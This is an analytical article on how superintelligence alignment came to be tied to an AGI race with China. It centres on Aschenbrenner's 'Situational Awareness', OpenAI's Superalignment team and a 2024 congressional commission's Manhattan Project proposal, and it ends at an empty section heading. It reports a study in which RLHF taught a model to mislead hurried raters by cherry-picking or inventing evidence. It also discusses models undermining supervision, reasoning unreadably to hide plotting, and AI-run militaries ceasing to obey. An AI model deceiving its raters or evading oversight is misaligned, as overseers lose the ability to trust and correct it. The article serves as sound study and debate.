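# Superintelligence alignment as a condition for winning an AGI race with China

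## What did aligning superintelligence mean before 2024?

Superintelligence alignment is the problem of getting AI systems far more capable than people to do what people intend. Since 2024 some American writers and officials have treated it as part of a race with China to build such systems first. The best-known text is "Situational Awareness", an essay series published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT). Later that year a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a government AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. The recommendation did not include alignment.

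People often confuse two claims in this literature. The first is that America has to win in order to have time for alignment, because only a country well ahead of its rival can slow down for safety work without being overtaken. The second is that America has to align its systems in order to win, because a superhuman system is no use to an owner who can't control it. But a country could build a long lead and fail to use it for alignment, or align its systems well and still finish second.

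Neither claim was prominent before 2024. The people most worried about alignment mostly described a danger to everyone, while those most worried about China were mostly thinking of more ordinary kinds of AI.

### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. OpenAI's 2018 charter uses an economic test, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, explained in its newsletter that AGI is about breadth, the ability to handle many different kinds of task as people do. A system could have that breadth without outperforming a competent person at any task.

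Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. A system aligned in this narrow sense may still do something terrible if its owner wants it to, which is one reason it might matter who the owner is. Superalignment is OpenAI's term for the hardest version of the problem, where the system is so much more capable than people that they can't check its work directly.

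An intelligence explosion is the very fast progress that would follow once AI systems do AI research themselves. Aschenbrenner defended the idea in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He thought a first automated research engineer might arrive in 2026 or 2027 and double the pace of research. The faster research would then overcome the engineer's remaining limitations, and a year or two later models might do all of the research. A lab could run the equivalent of 100 million researchers, or perhaps 100,000 at a hundred times human speed. He expected AI research to take off before other fields because it happens entirely on computers.

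Patel wasn't convinced, pointing out that the world has something like a hundred times more researchers than it had a century ago, but progress is not a hundred times faster. He also doubted that anyone would know how to manage a million AI researchers, given how badly most companies manage people. Aschenbrenner replied that ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so a growing research effort naturally produces only steady progress, and the size of the effort still matters.

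An intelligence explosion would leave little time to solve alignment. If Aschenbrenner's account is roughly right, a lab's AI systems might go from producing work its staff can check to producing work they can't in about a year.

### Why human ratings run out

The main alignment technique of 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second one scores highly. Because this procedure rewards answers that raters approve of, it rewards truth only so far as raters can tell true answers from false ones.

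*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed on a small scale what happens when people can't properly check a model's answers. The researchers gave a language model passages of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), each with a question and two possible answers. The model had to pick an answer and argue for it. Raters then had three minutes to decide whether it was right, too short a time to read the passage carefully. The researchers knew the correct answers because other people had worked them out with no time limit.

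Before RLHF, the raters accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers. After RLHF on human-style ratings, they accepted 65.1%, though the model's accuracy barely changed. They now misjudged 58.5% of all answers, which is worse than random guessing. The model had learned to select favourable evidence or invent it. On programming tasks, where raters had ten minutes and could run their own tests, the trained model wrote code that was harder to read and more often got past the raters despite being wrong. The experimenters used a standard training method and did not set out to make the model deceptive. The deception arose because a wrong answer can look good to a rater in a hurry.

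The time limit is an imperfect stand-in for a gap in ability. These were small models, and a rater given an afternoon could have caught the errors. More time might not help a rater check a superintelligent system. In the Patel interview, Aschenbrenner gave the example of a million lines of complex code, which a human rater would not understand at all.

### A danger to everyone

People at the leading AI companies were making the argument about human ratings in 2023, before anyone had run this experiment, and they linked it to a very large danger. They presented that danger as global and proposed global remedies.

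In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (22 May 2023), three of the company's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that it was conceivable that AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years. They wanted the leading developers to coordinate, and suggested that major governments could set up a joint project for existing efforts to join, or that everyone could agree to limit how fast the most advanced systems improve each year. They also thought the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" (the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities), with authority over any effort above a certain level of capability or computing power. The new agency could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. They called the technical means of making a superintelligence safe an open research question.

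Altman, Brockman and Sutskever did not call for a halt, arguing that preventing superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime and that even this might fail. They imagined a project that "major governments around the world" would set up together, whereas the American proposals of 2024 involved only one government.

Eight days later, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that called reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a "global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and AI professors from Chinese universities. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, pointed out that the world had successfully cooperated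 to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and called for the same level of effort on AI.

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Sutskever and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment, would lead the team, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured to date. Sutskever and Leike wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction, and that nobody yet knew how to steer such a system. They argued that methods like RLHF would not scale, because people wouldn't be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. A footnote added that a model might learn to detect the supervision and undermine it. The team planned to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher and then have many copies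 of it do most of the alignment work.

The team planned to share its results widely and considered helping to align other companies' models part of its job. That would be an odd promise if the team saw alignment as a strategic asset. The announcement lists Aschenbrenner as a contributor.

Governments took up a milder version in November, when Britain held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, through misuse or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It described many of the risks as "inherently international in nature" and best addressed through cooperation.

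The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration agreed to study the risks of AI together, keep talking, and make their own policies, which might differ with national circumstances. They accepted no limits on what they could build and appointed no inspectors. The declaration does not mention superintelligence, but in it the United States and China both described loss of control over AI as a shared problem.

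### The older talk of competition

Talk of an AI race predates all of these texts, although the competitors vary. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" and promised that, if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing and help. The rivals in the charter are other developers, and no country is mentioned.

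Policymakers in Washington were concerned with a different race. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body of 15 technologists, executives, academics and security officials, delivered its final report to Congress. Eric Schmidt, who had run Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that "we must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China". They described China as an AI peer in many areas that aimed to lead the world within a decade. They also said its government used AI for repression and surveillance, which made the contest one of values as well as power. They wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. They also wanted $40 billion for AI research and development and perhaps $35 billion for domestic chip factories, since a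 single plant 110 miles from China made most of the world's best chips.

The letter discusses AI only as a tool, used in cyberattacks, disinformation and cheap drones with clever software. Schmidt and Work do not mention AGI, alignment or the possibility that an American system might escape American control. The commission also told Congress that the United States could compete without ending collaborative AI research with China, as Klein reported in the South China Morning Post.

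Samuel Hammond's proposal came closest to the later argument. Hammond, an economist at a Washington think tank, called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety in Politico in May 2023 and gave the details a week later in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). Forecasters had recently moved their estimate for a weak form of AGI from about 2040 to 2026, and he didn't believe normal government processes could keep up.

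Hammond's project would compel OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence and to work together on safety and alignment. It would build government data centres disconnected from outside networks to keep dangerous models from escaping onto the internet. Academics would get access to large models to study how they work inside, and the government would get computing power to train its own models. He sorted research into tiers, as biology laboratories do. Most commercial work would continue undisturbed. A company that wanted to build something a step beyond GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, would have to accept safety tests and outside audits, and keep its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private. The largest training runs could take place only inside the government's secure facilities.

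Hammond wanted the government to build more powerful models than companies could afford, including some that might be dangerous. He noted that the original Manhattan Project had set out to master atomic weapons, not to slow them down. Spending several billion dollars would give the government a look at what was coming, years before building it made commercial sense. Hammond admitted that this might produce a superintelligence by accident, but he preferred to run that risk under controlled conditions. He argued that if alignment proved hopelessly hard, the project would at least supply real evidence for shutting everything down. The argument has a gap, because by his own account the experiment that supplied this evidence might itself go wrong.

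Hammond's proposal put a crash programme, secure data centres and alignment research under federal control. He hoped to forestall an arms race between the three companies, and his post does not mention China. He also saw the project as a first step towards an international agency, since the idea for the IAEA had grown out of the Manhattan Project. Schmidt and Work treated China as the adversary but did not discuss alignment. The two conversations came together in 2024, mostly through Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had spent the previous year on OpenAI's Superalignment team.

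### Spring 2024 at OpenAI

The team lasted less than a year. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that half a dozen people who knew the team's work all said it never received anything close to the promised share. OpenAI had never made clear how it would calculate the 20%, or whether most of it might come only in the fourth year. It routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. Most of Kahn's sources thought the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members tried and failed to remove Altman as chief executive, though one said the team had been short of computing power from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

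Sutskever and Leike left in mid-May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had at times struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team, which had about 25 members. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said it had begun integrating the work more deeply with its other research some weeks earlier. Altman conceded that Leike was right about how much remained to be done. He and Brockman then posted a longer reply thanking Leike. Kahn read it as putting much more weight on testing the models already in development than on theories about how to make later ones safe.

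Aschenbrenner had already left OpenAI. In April, Woo and Palazzolo of The Information, a technology news site, reported that the company had fired him and a colleague for allegedly leaking information. Their source was one unnamed person, and it wasn't clear what information the two were accused of leaking.

He told Patel in June that the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI. He had removed what he thought sensitive and shown it to three outside researchers for comment, which he said was normal at the company. When he pressed OpenAI to name the confidential part, it pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He believed the real cause of his dismissal was a memo he had written in 2023, which argued that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its model weights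 or key methods. After a serious security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to members of the board, and OpenAI formally warned him for doing so. By his account, the company told him when it fired him that he would have received only a warning this time if he had not already been given one over the memo.

OpenAI denies the connection. Liz Bourgeois, a spokesperson, told The New York Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation" (the report also ran in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, 2024). She also disputed his description of the company's security. In the part of her statement that CryptoSlate printed, she said OpenAI had dealt with the incident in question and informed the board before he joined. This seems to conflict with his chronology, which places the incident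 a few weeks after a memo he wrote as an employee, unless the two sides mean different incidents. Otherwise, the dispute is between his recollection of what the company told him and a spokesperson's denial.

Leopold Aschenbrenner told Dwarkesh Patel that one of OpenAI's lesser complaints against him was about how he discussed policy with outsiders. By his account, he had told several of them, including someone at a think tank, that AGI would end up as a government project. Two months after his dismissal, he made that case publicly in "Situational Awareness".

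## How does "Situational Awareness" tie alignment to beating China?

Leopold Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the 165-page *Situational Awareness* (2024), as The New Atlantis recounts in *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. So he stood to gain if readers believed him, and he didn't hide it. His chapter on data centres ends with a hint that shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, were still too cheap.

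He never sets out his argument step by step. Alignment, security and China each get an essay, and much of what connects them sits in asides and footnotes. Put in order, the steps are roughly these:

1. AI that can do the work of an AI researcher is plausible by 2027. Once it exists, automated research could fit a decade of progress into a year or less.
2. A country that leads on superintelligence by a few years, or perhaps a few months, gains a decisive advantage, meaning a military superiority that its rival can neither resist nor deter.
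3. China can compete, by building more than America does and by stealing what American labs discover.
4. Nobody yet knows how to align superintelligence. The problem is solvable, but it may take a six-month delay, or a large share of all computing power, at the most dangerous moment.
5. A treaty to slow down would collapse, because either side could break out of it and win everything.
6. Time for alignment can therefore come only from a lead. A country two years ahead can slow down, and a country two months ahead can't.
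7. Private companies can't protect such a lead or agree on how to spend it, so the government has to.
8. Once China can see that it will lose, America offers it a deal.

### A decade of progress in a year

Aschenbrenner arrives at his 2027 date for AGI by extending trends. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI* he counts orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of "effective compute", or computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude. Over the same years, by his reckoning, OpenAI's models went from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. He expected another 3 to 6 orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, with a best guess of 5, a factor of 100,000. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", his word for removing obvious handicaps, for instance by training a model to think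 at length before it answers or to operate a computer. A second jump as large as the first would take models from the level of a smart high-school student to that of an expert or beyond.

Aschenbrenner sets a high bar for AGI, which he defines as a system that could fully do his own job or his friends' jobs, including the work of an AI researcher, and in effect any remote job. He admits that the error bars on his forecast are large and that there is a "very real chance" of progress stalling if labs run out of text to train on.

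The next essay, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, gives the numbers behind the intelligence explosion. A leading lab in 2024 had a few hundred researchers. The 100 million automated researchers that Aschenbrenner described to Patel would run on the tens of millions of AI chips he expected by 2027. They would have to share a limited supply of chips for their experiments, which he considered the most important bottleneck. He therefore claimed that a million times more research effort would make progress only ten times faster, which is still enough to fit a decade of algorithmic improvement, or about five orders of magnitude, into one year.

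"Situational Awareness" makes a rough calculation of whether automated AI research could sustain its own progress. It estimates that algorithms became about 100 times more efficient in four years, while a leading lab's research staff grew perhaps tenfold. A 100-fold gain in efficiency would let a lab run 100 times as many automated researchers, and the next 100-fold gain would need only ten times as many, so each round would supply more than enough researchers for the next. But this attributes the whole gain to added researchers. By the paper's own trend line, computing power also grew about 100-fold over four years, and that surely explains some of the gain.

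Aschenbrenner reports that his friend James Bradbury raised a version of this objection. Bradbury asked why tens of thousands of academics contribute so little to the leading models if research effort matters so much, and answered that they don't have the chips. Aschenbrenner replied that most academics had been working on the wrong problems, without the know-how that labs keep private. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that the chips were unimportant.

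### The Gulf War and the bomb

Aschenbrenner bases the claim about decisive advantage on a comparison with the 1991 Gulf War in *The Free World Must Prevail*, the essay of "Situational Awareness" that deals with China. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead and more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years.

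Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could compress a century of military technology into less than a decade. Each year would then bring more than ten years of ordinary progress, so a lead of two or three years would be about as large as the US-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War.

But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and China does. Aschenbrenner thinks the advantage would probably be big enough even to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could be used. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones could slip across a border and sabotage missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. These are guesses about weapons that nobody has built, and they would have to work almost perfectly, since a country with only a handful of warheads left can still destroy several cities. They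 would also take time to manufacture, so the leading country would have to stay ahead long enough to build and deploy them.

"Situational Awareness" goes further and says that if the intelligence explosion is fast, "a lead of mere months could be decisive", perhaps because superhuman hacking could shut down a rival's armed forces. There is even less evidence for this. Yet the rest of the argument depends heavily on it, because it implies that every month spent on safety might lose the war.

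Aschenbrenner cares who wins because a dictator with superintelligence might never fall. Robot soldiers and police would obey one person, and nobody could stage a coup or a revolt. Alignment in the narrow sense wouldn't prevent this, since a dictator would want a perfectly aligned robot army. Aschenbrenner says he prefers democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are and wants a system that can correct its mistakes. He concedes that an American leader would also be tempted to crush opposition, and hopes the Constitution would hold.

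### How China could catch up

In 2024 Aschenbrenner rated Chinese models as comparable at best to those of second-tier American labs, but his argument was about what China could do if its leaders came to believe in AGI. Huawei's Chinese-made Ascend 910B chip was only two to three times worse than an equivalent Nvidia chip in performance per dollar. He expected electricity to matter more than chips eventually. The largest training cluster he foresaw for around 2030 would cost a trillion dollars and draw 100 gigawatts, about a fifth of what America generated in 2024. In ten years China had added generating capacity roughly equal to the United States' total.

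America's advantage was in algorithms, and Aschenbrenner thought it might come to be worth as much as having a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. It was also easy to lose. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he predicted that American labs would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months, since a researcher could explain many of them in a short conversation. Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security of any AI lab, rated its own security 0 on a scale of 0 to 4, where level 4 gives a company some chance of withstanding attacks by the most capable states.

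The worst case in "Situational Awareness" is that China steals a lab's model weights just as the lab automates its own research. China could put the stolen copies to work immediately, erasing America's lead, however large. If China also skipped the precautions that slowed America, it might reach superintelligence first.

In "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner was surer of China's abilities than of the Communist Party's intentions, which he wrote that he did not know. He thought the Party probably hadn't recognized the importance of AGI yet, and that China's government might prove incompetent or stifle AI with regulation. He still wanted America to plan for an all-out Chinese effort, so the race he described is partly a planning assumption.

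### Where the time for alignment comes from

In *IIIc. Superalignment*, Aschenbrenner is fairly optimistic about alignment research. He calls himself "not a doomer" and says misaligned superintelligence is probably not the biggest risk from AI. He worries more about new weapons, destructive wars and permanent dictatorship. Much like his old team, he plans to align systems somewhat more capable than people, then have them work out how to align their successors.

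The speed of AI progress scares Aschenbrenner. Over the year or so in which a lab's staff lose the ability to check its systems' work, failures could go from embarrassing to catastrophic. He expects the first AGIs to reason in readable English, which would let people catch them plotting, but later ones to reason in some internal form that nobody could read. Much of the safety evidence a lab gathered at the start of the year might no longer apply by the end.

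In "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests that AI labs may have to slow down for safety, either by "delaying by 6 months in the middle of the intelligence explosion" or by moving a large fraction of their computing power from making systems more capable to making them safe. He doubts that the labs would do either, and says none has shown much willingness to make a large sacrifice for safety. His own team at OpenAI never received most of the computing power the company had promised it.

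Aschenbrenner calls the hope that America and China could agree to stop together "fanciful". He argues that by the time both governments believe in AGI enough to worry about its safety, they will also believe that finishing a few months behind could mean staying behind for good. A footnote compares this with nuclear arms control. The cuts of the 1980s were stable because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a secret crash programme could not have changed much. An agreement to have no nuclear weapons at all would be unstable, because the first country to cheat would overmatch everyone else. He thinks a pause on superintelligence would be unstable for the same reason. He doesn't discuss inspection, though a programme on anything like the scale he describes would be hard to hide.

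Aschenbrenner rules out treaties, so a lead over China is the only remaining way to make time for safety work. A country that is far enough ahead can "cash in" parts of its lead, as he puts it, by pausing development to do that work. If the work takes six months, a country that starts two years ahead will still be 18 months ahead afterward, but one that starts two months ahead will be four months behind, which he thinks could be decisive.

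A lead over China leaves time to delay for safety work, but someone still has to decide to delay. If a few months can be decisive, a government that is 18 months ahead has a military reason to want a 24-month lead. Aschenbrenner assumes that it would use that time for safety work instead, but offers little argument for this.

### Why only a government, and what China gets

*IV. The Project* describes a government-led effort to build AGI and superintelligence. One reason for it is to stop China from stealing the model weights. A security expert told Aschenbrenner that China could probably still steal them even after a private company's crash security programme, if it made that its first priority. Reducing the risk to a single-digit percentage would more or less require a government project, with vetted staff, guarded data centres and the threat of prison for leaks. Aschenbrenner also thinks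 it absurd to leave a weapon this powerful under the command of a chief executive or a non-profit board.

The reason most relevant to alignment is that no single company controls the national lead. If one American lab is two years ahead of China but only two months ahead of the next American lab, it can't pause for long without the other lab overtaking it. Aschenbrenner notes that Western labs would have to coordinate before they could "spend some of our lead". He thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow for a year in which the facts change every week, and he expects the labs to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a single national effort.

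Aschenbrenner says that his main claim about the Project, a government-led effort to build AGI, is "not normative, but descriptive". He predicts that the government will take over AGI development by 2027 or 2028 whether or not anyone likes it. But he also calls the Project the only sane option and says that it had better start early. A reader who accepts the forecast but rejects the advice could still try to prevent the Project, and calling it inevitable makes that look pointless. I would not put much weight on his distinction between forecast and advice.

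"Situational Awareness" proposes offering China a deal once it is clear that America will win decisively. America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would give up its own superintelligence project and accept limits on dangerous uses. Aschenbrenner models this on the bargain over nuclear energy, in which countries got help with civilian reactors in exchange for forgoing the bomb. His objection to treaties doesn't apply to this deal because by then China couldn't win by breaking it.

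The deal requires China to trust a promise from a country that, according to "Situational Awareness", could destroy China's nuclear forces with little loss to itself. It also requires China to wait, though Aschenbrenner predicts in another footnote a strong incentive to attack a rival's data centres before the rival's lead becomes permanent. He admits that the deal is partly meant to prevent such an attack.

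### Which way the dependence runs

Aschenbrenner plainly believes that America needs to win in order to have time for alignment, which is a different claim from needing alignment in order to win. He writes that every month of lead will matter for safety, and that a healthy lead gives the margin to "get safety right". In *V. Parting Thoughts* he adds in brackets that American leadership is realistically "the only path to safe AGI".

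The second claim is much harder to find, though one passage, the warning about a "pyrrhic victory", resembles it. "Situational Awareness" argues that if America and China are neck and neck, both will rush through the intelligence explosion, and even if America inches ahead, the struggle will have brought the world to the brink of self-destruction. An unaligned system is one of the dangers, but the passage gives at least as much attention to new weapons that keep upsetting deterrence and to other states that might have stolen the weights. The remedy it proposes is a bigger lead, which returns to the first claim.

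He comes closest to the second claim when he writes about the armed forces. He expects AI systems to be running much of the military within a few years, because a country that refuses to hand over control will lose to one that hands it over. He also expects promises to keep a human in charge of every decision to be broken, as old promises not to connect AI to the internet were. These systems would have goals nobody had chosen directly and would reason in ways nobody could follow. Unless someone solves alignment, he sees "no particular reason" to expect them to keep obeying people in the long run. Failures might start with a drone swarm that exceeds its orders and could end in something like a robot rebellion.

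Aschenbrenner doesn't explicitly argue that a country must align superintelligence in order to win, though his premises support that argument, since a country whose army stops taking orders hasn't won anything. He never argues that the side with better alignment would field better weapons, or that China would lose because its systems were unreliable. He advises keeping superintelligence in an isolated laboratory for as long as possible, having it invent weapons there, and deploying only the simpler weapons. He expects events to force the military to go further fairly quickly.

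"Situational Awareness" mostly treats caution as a handicap. It says China might overtake America after stealing its AI technology because China would take fewer precautions. If alignment helped a country win, the less careful side would fall behind. The paper mainly presents alignment as something a country has time to work on if it is already ahead.

### A three-month delay and a stolen model

In the essay on the Project, Aschenbrenner illustrates the difficulty with a scenario in which officials are in the middle of the intelligence explosion. Their alignment measurements look ambiguous: things might be fine, but there are signs that the next generation of systems could go wrong. A three-month delay would give them more confidence. Then they receive intelligence reports that China has stolen the weights and started its own intelligence explosion, and they have to decide whether to delay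 anyway.

Aschenbrenner doesn't answer the question. He writes that the country will need a chain of command serious enough to make such decisions, and that he isn't confident a government project would be competent at making them. His essay on superalignment has a shorter version of the same scene, with China "right on our heels", and he doesn't answer the question there either.

His other premises suggest that a theft would make delay much more dangerous. Before the theft, America may have been two years ahead, and a three-month delay would have left most of that lead intact. Afterward, China has the same model and the lead is close to zero, so the same delay could leave America three months behind. If months can be decisive, that might mean defeat. The essay on security reaches this conclusion almost in passing, saying that after such a theft America "would also have to race" to avoid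 Chinese domination, and would have to take enormous safety risks to do so.

"Situational Awareness" recommends delaying when America has a secure lead and racing when it doesn't. It has no third option for the case it describes. Its most useful advice is to prevent the theft, which is why it says security may be the most important thing to work on, but that advice comes too late for officials who are already reading the intelligence report.

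Another problem with racing is that it protects against only one outcome, in which China builds a superintelligence that works and obeys. China has stolen the same model, with the same warning signs. If its successor might escape American control, it might also escape Chinese control, probably more easily if China is less careful. Racing does nothing to reduce that risk, and it adds the risk of an American system going rogue.

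Whether that protection is worth the risk depends on how much safer three months would make the American system, and on how much worse Chinese domination would be than losing control of AI. Aschenbrenner estimates neither, but he says that misalignment is probably not the biggest danger and that dictators with superintelligence might dominate for billions of years, which suggests he would lean towards racing. A reader who took the opposite view on both points could accept most of his other premises and still choose the delay. The officials could also tell Beijing what their measurements showed, which would give China the same reason to be afraid. Aschenbrenner doesn't consider this option, presumably because he has already given up on agreements made before one side is winning.

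### The forecasts in December 2026

Aschenbrenner put dates on his forecasts, and some of those dates have passed. He expected models to beat people with PhDs at raw problem-solving by about 2025 or 2026, and AI has since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. He also expected agents that work alone on a project to replace chatbots, and models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

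His investment forecast also looks good. He predicted that total AI investment would reach $1 trillion a year by 2027, and the research group Epoch AI, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, describes capital spending on AI as already approaching $1 trillion. His electricity forecast was probably too high. He predicted a 1-gigawatt cluster in 2026 and a 10-gigawatt cluster in 2028. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, it grows about fivefold in two years, half the tenfold growth he expected.

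The forecast that matters most for the argument is the automated researcher. Besides his headline date of 2027, Aschenbrenner gave a slower timetable in case the last parts of a researcher's job proved hard to automate:

| Years | What he expected | Pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–27 | A first automated engineer, with blind spots in other areas | 1.5 to 2 times faster |
| 2027–28 | Systems that automate more than 90% of AI research | At least 3 times faster |
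| 2028–29 | Full automation, leading to superintelligence | At least 10 times faster |

December 2026 looks a lot like the first row. AI writes most of the code at the leading labs and does a growing share of their research, but it isn't yet an automated researcher by Aschenbrenner's definition. His date of 2027 won't pass for another year, and it looks far less eccentric than when he published it.

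The most detailed early attack on that date was *AI Timelines and National Security*, by Trent Kannegieter (2024), a technology executive about to start law school. He argued that the forecast rested on several leaps of faith. He called the comparison with a high-school student misleading, since teenagers can drive and can be trusted not to invent court cases for a legal brief. He thought language models couldn't reason and only matched patterns in their training data. GPT-4 never got more than 10% of sums right once the numbers reached five digits, and the best model scored 43% on a set of abstract puzzles where people averaged 84%. He added that labs might run out of good public data by about 2028, and that nobody knew how to stop models from making things up.

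The objection about reasoning has held up poorly. Kannegieter said that progress would need more than scale, and Aschenbrenner agreed, which is why he emphasized unhobbling so much. Labs then did roughly what he had described and trained models to reason at length before answering. It is hard to argue that systems that solve famous mathematical problems are only matching patterns, or at least that pattern matching stops them from doing research. A shortage of data didn't stop progress either.

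Kannegieter's argument about reliability was stronger. He warned that a research system that puts fabrications in its work and then builds on them would soon be useless, however capable it was otherwise. He also complained that Aschenbrenner made his caveats less prominent than his much more confident headlines. That complaint is fair, because Aschenbrenner wrote "Before the decade is out, we will have built superintelligence" even though the forecast has large error bars.

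Kannegieter thought the date mattered because of what leaders might do if they believed it. He wrote that officials who think a decisive contest will be over in three years can rationalise almost anything, and he recalled the red scares and the Vietnam War. A decade's delay would leave time for alignment research and for building trust between governments. As of December 2026, nobody can count on that decade. This makes safety work more urgent, but it doesn't show that Aschenbrenner's remedy is right.

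### Who read it

People outside AI quickly noticed the series. Lawfare, a publication on national security and law, ran Kannegieter's reply within two months. In September 2024 Aschenbrenner discussed the essays with the economist Erik Brynjolfsson at a public seminar, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Situational Awareness* (2024). Ivanka Trump shared the series on social media. The notes to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on the security of a possible national programme, link to her post and to the series.

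That is good evidence of attention in and around Washington, but weak evidence of influence on policy. An anonymous online post, *Antidote to situational awareness*, asserts that the essays deeply influenced the national security apparatus and the Trump administration, but its only evidence is Ivanka Trump's repost. Officials may have read the series and acted on it, but showing that would take a named official, a memo or a decision that cites it.

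## What government project was proposed, and has it been built?

In November 2024, five months after "Situational Awareness" appeared, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) asked Congress for something that sounded a lot like Aschenbrenner's Project. Congress had created the commission in 2000 to study how trade and economic ties with China affect American security. The leaders of both parties in Congress appoint its twelve members, who hold hearings, receive classified briefings and publish a report every autumn. They can only advise, and any programme they propose needs a law and money from Congress.

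The first of the 32 recommendations in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All twelve commissioners voted to submit the report, and they listed this recommendation among the ten they considered most important. But the vote was on the whole document, which also covers cheap online imports, biotechnology and Taiwan, so it doesn't show that each commissioner had thought hard about racing to AGI.

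### Contracts and a place in the queue

The commissioners recommended that Congress give the executive branch money and the authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. Federal agencies mostly run on annual budgets, but a company is more willing to build a data centre for a customer who can commit for several years. The commissioners did not specify a sum, an agency to run the programme or a completion date.

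They also wanted the secretary of defense to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating. Under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, the government can make companies fill certain orders before others. A DO rating moves an order ahead of ordinary commercial orders. A DX rating, which the secretary of defense reserves for programmes of the highest national urgency, moves it ahead of DO orders too. Project Apollo had a DX rating in the 1960s. A company that accepts a rated order must put the same rating on the orders it places with its own suppliers. If an AGI data centre and a city's power company both needed a transformer this year, and the factory could make only one, the data centre would get it.

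A rating changes which buyers get transformers first, but it doesn't increase the number produced, and it doesn't bind factories in China. USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, the chapter of its 2024 report that covers AI, cites a count of about 450 large transformers that the United States imported from China between 2006 and 2023. The commissioners worried that Chinese equipment in the power grid could give Beijing a way to sabotage it. An AGI programme would draw an enormous amount of power from the same grid.

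Aschenbrenner wanted the labs merged and put under a government chain of command, but the Commission's two measures would do neither. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea to his colleagues, told Axios in February 2025 that the programme would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the Commission had largely left the details to the executive branch. He added that the Manhattan Project and Apollo had also relied on contracts with industry. That is true (DuPont built and ran the reactors that made plutonium for the bomb), but an army general ran the Manhattan Project and the government owned the plants.

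It is also unclear what the programme would build. The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that matched an ordinary professional in every field would meet the first half of the definition but not the second, which describes something much closer to superintelligence. The difference matters greatly for alignment because a programme aimed at the second half would be racing to build systems that its own staff couldn't supervise. The version on the Commission's website, USCC's *Recommendations*, has "usurp" where the printed report has "surpass", presumably by mistake.

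### What the Commission wrote about safety

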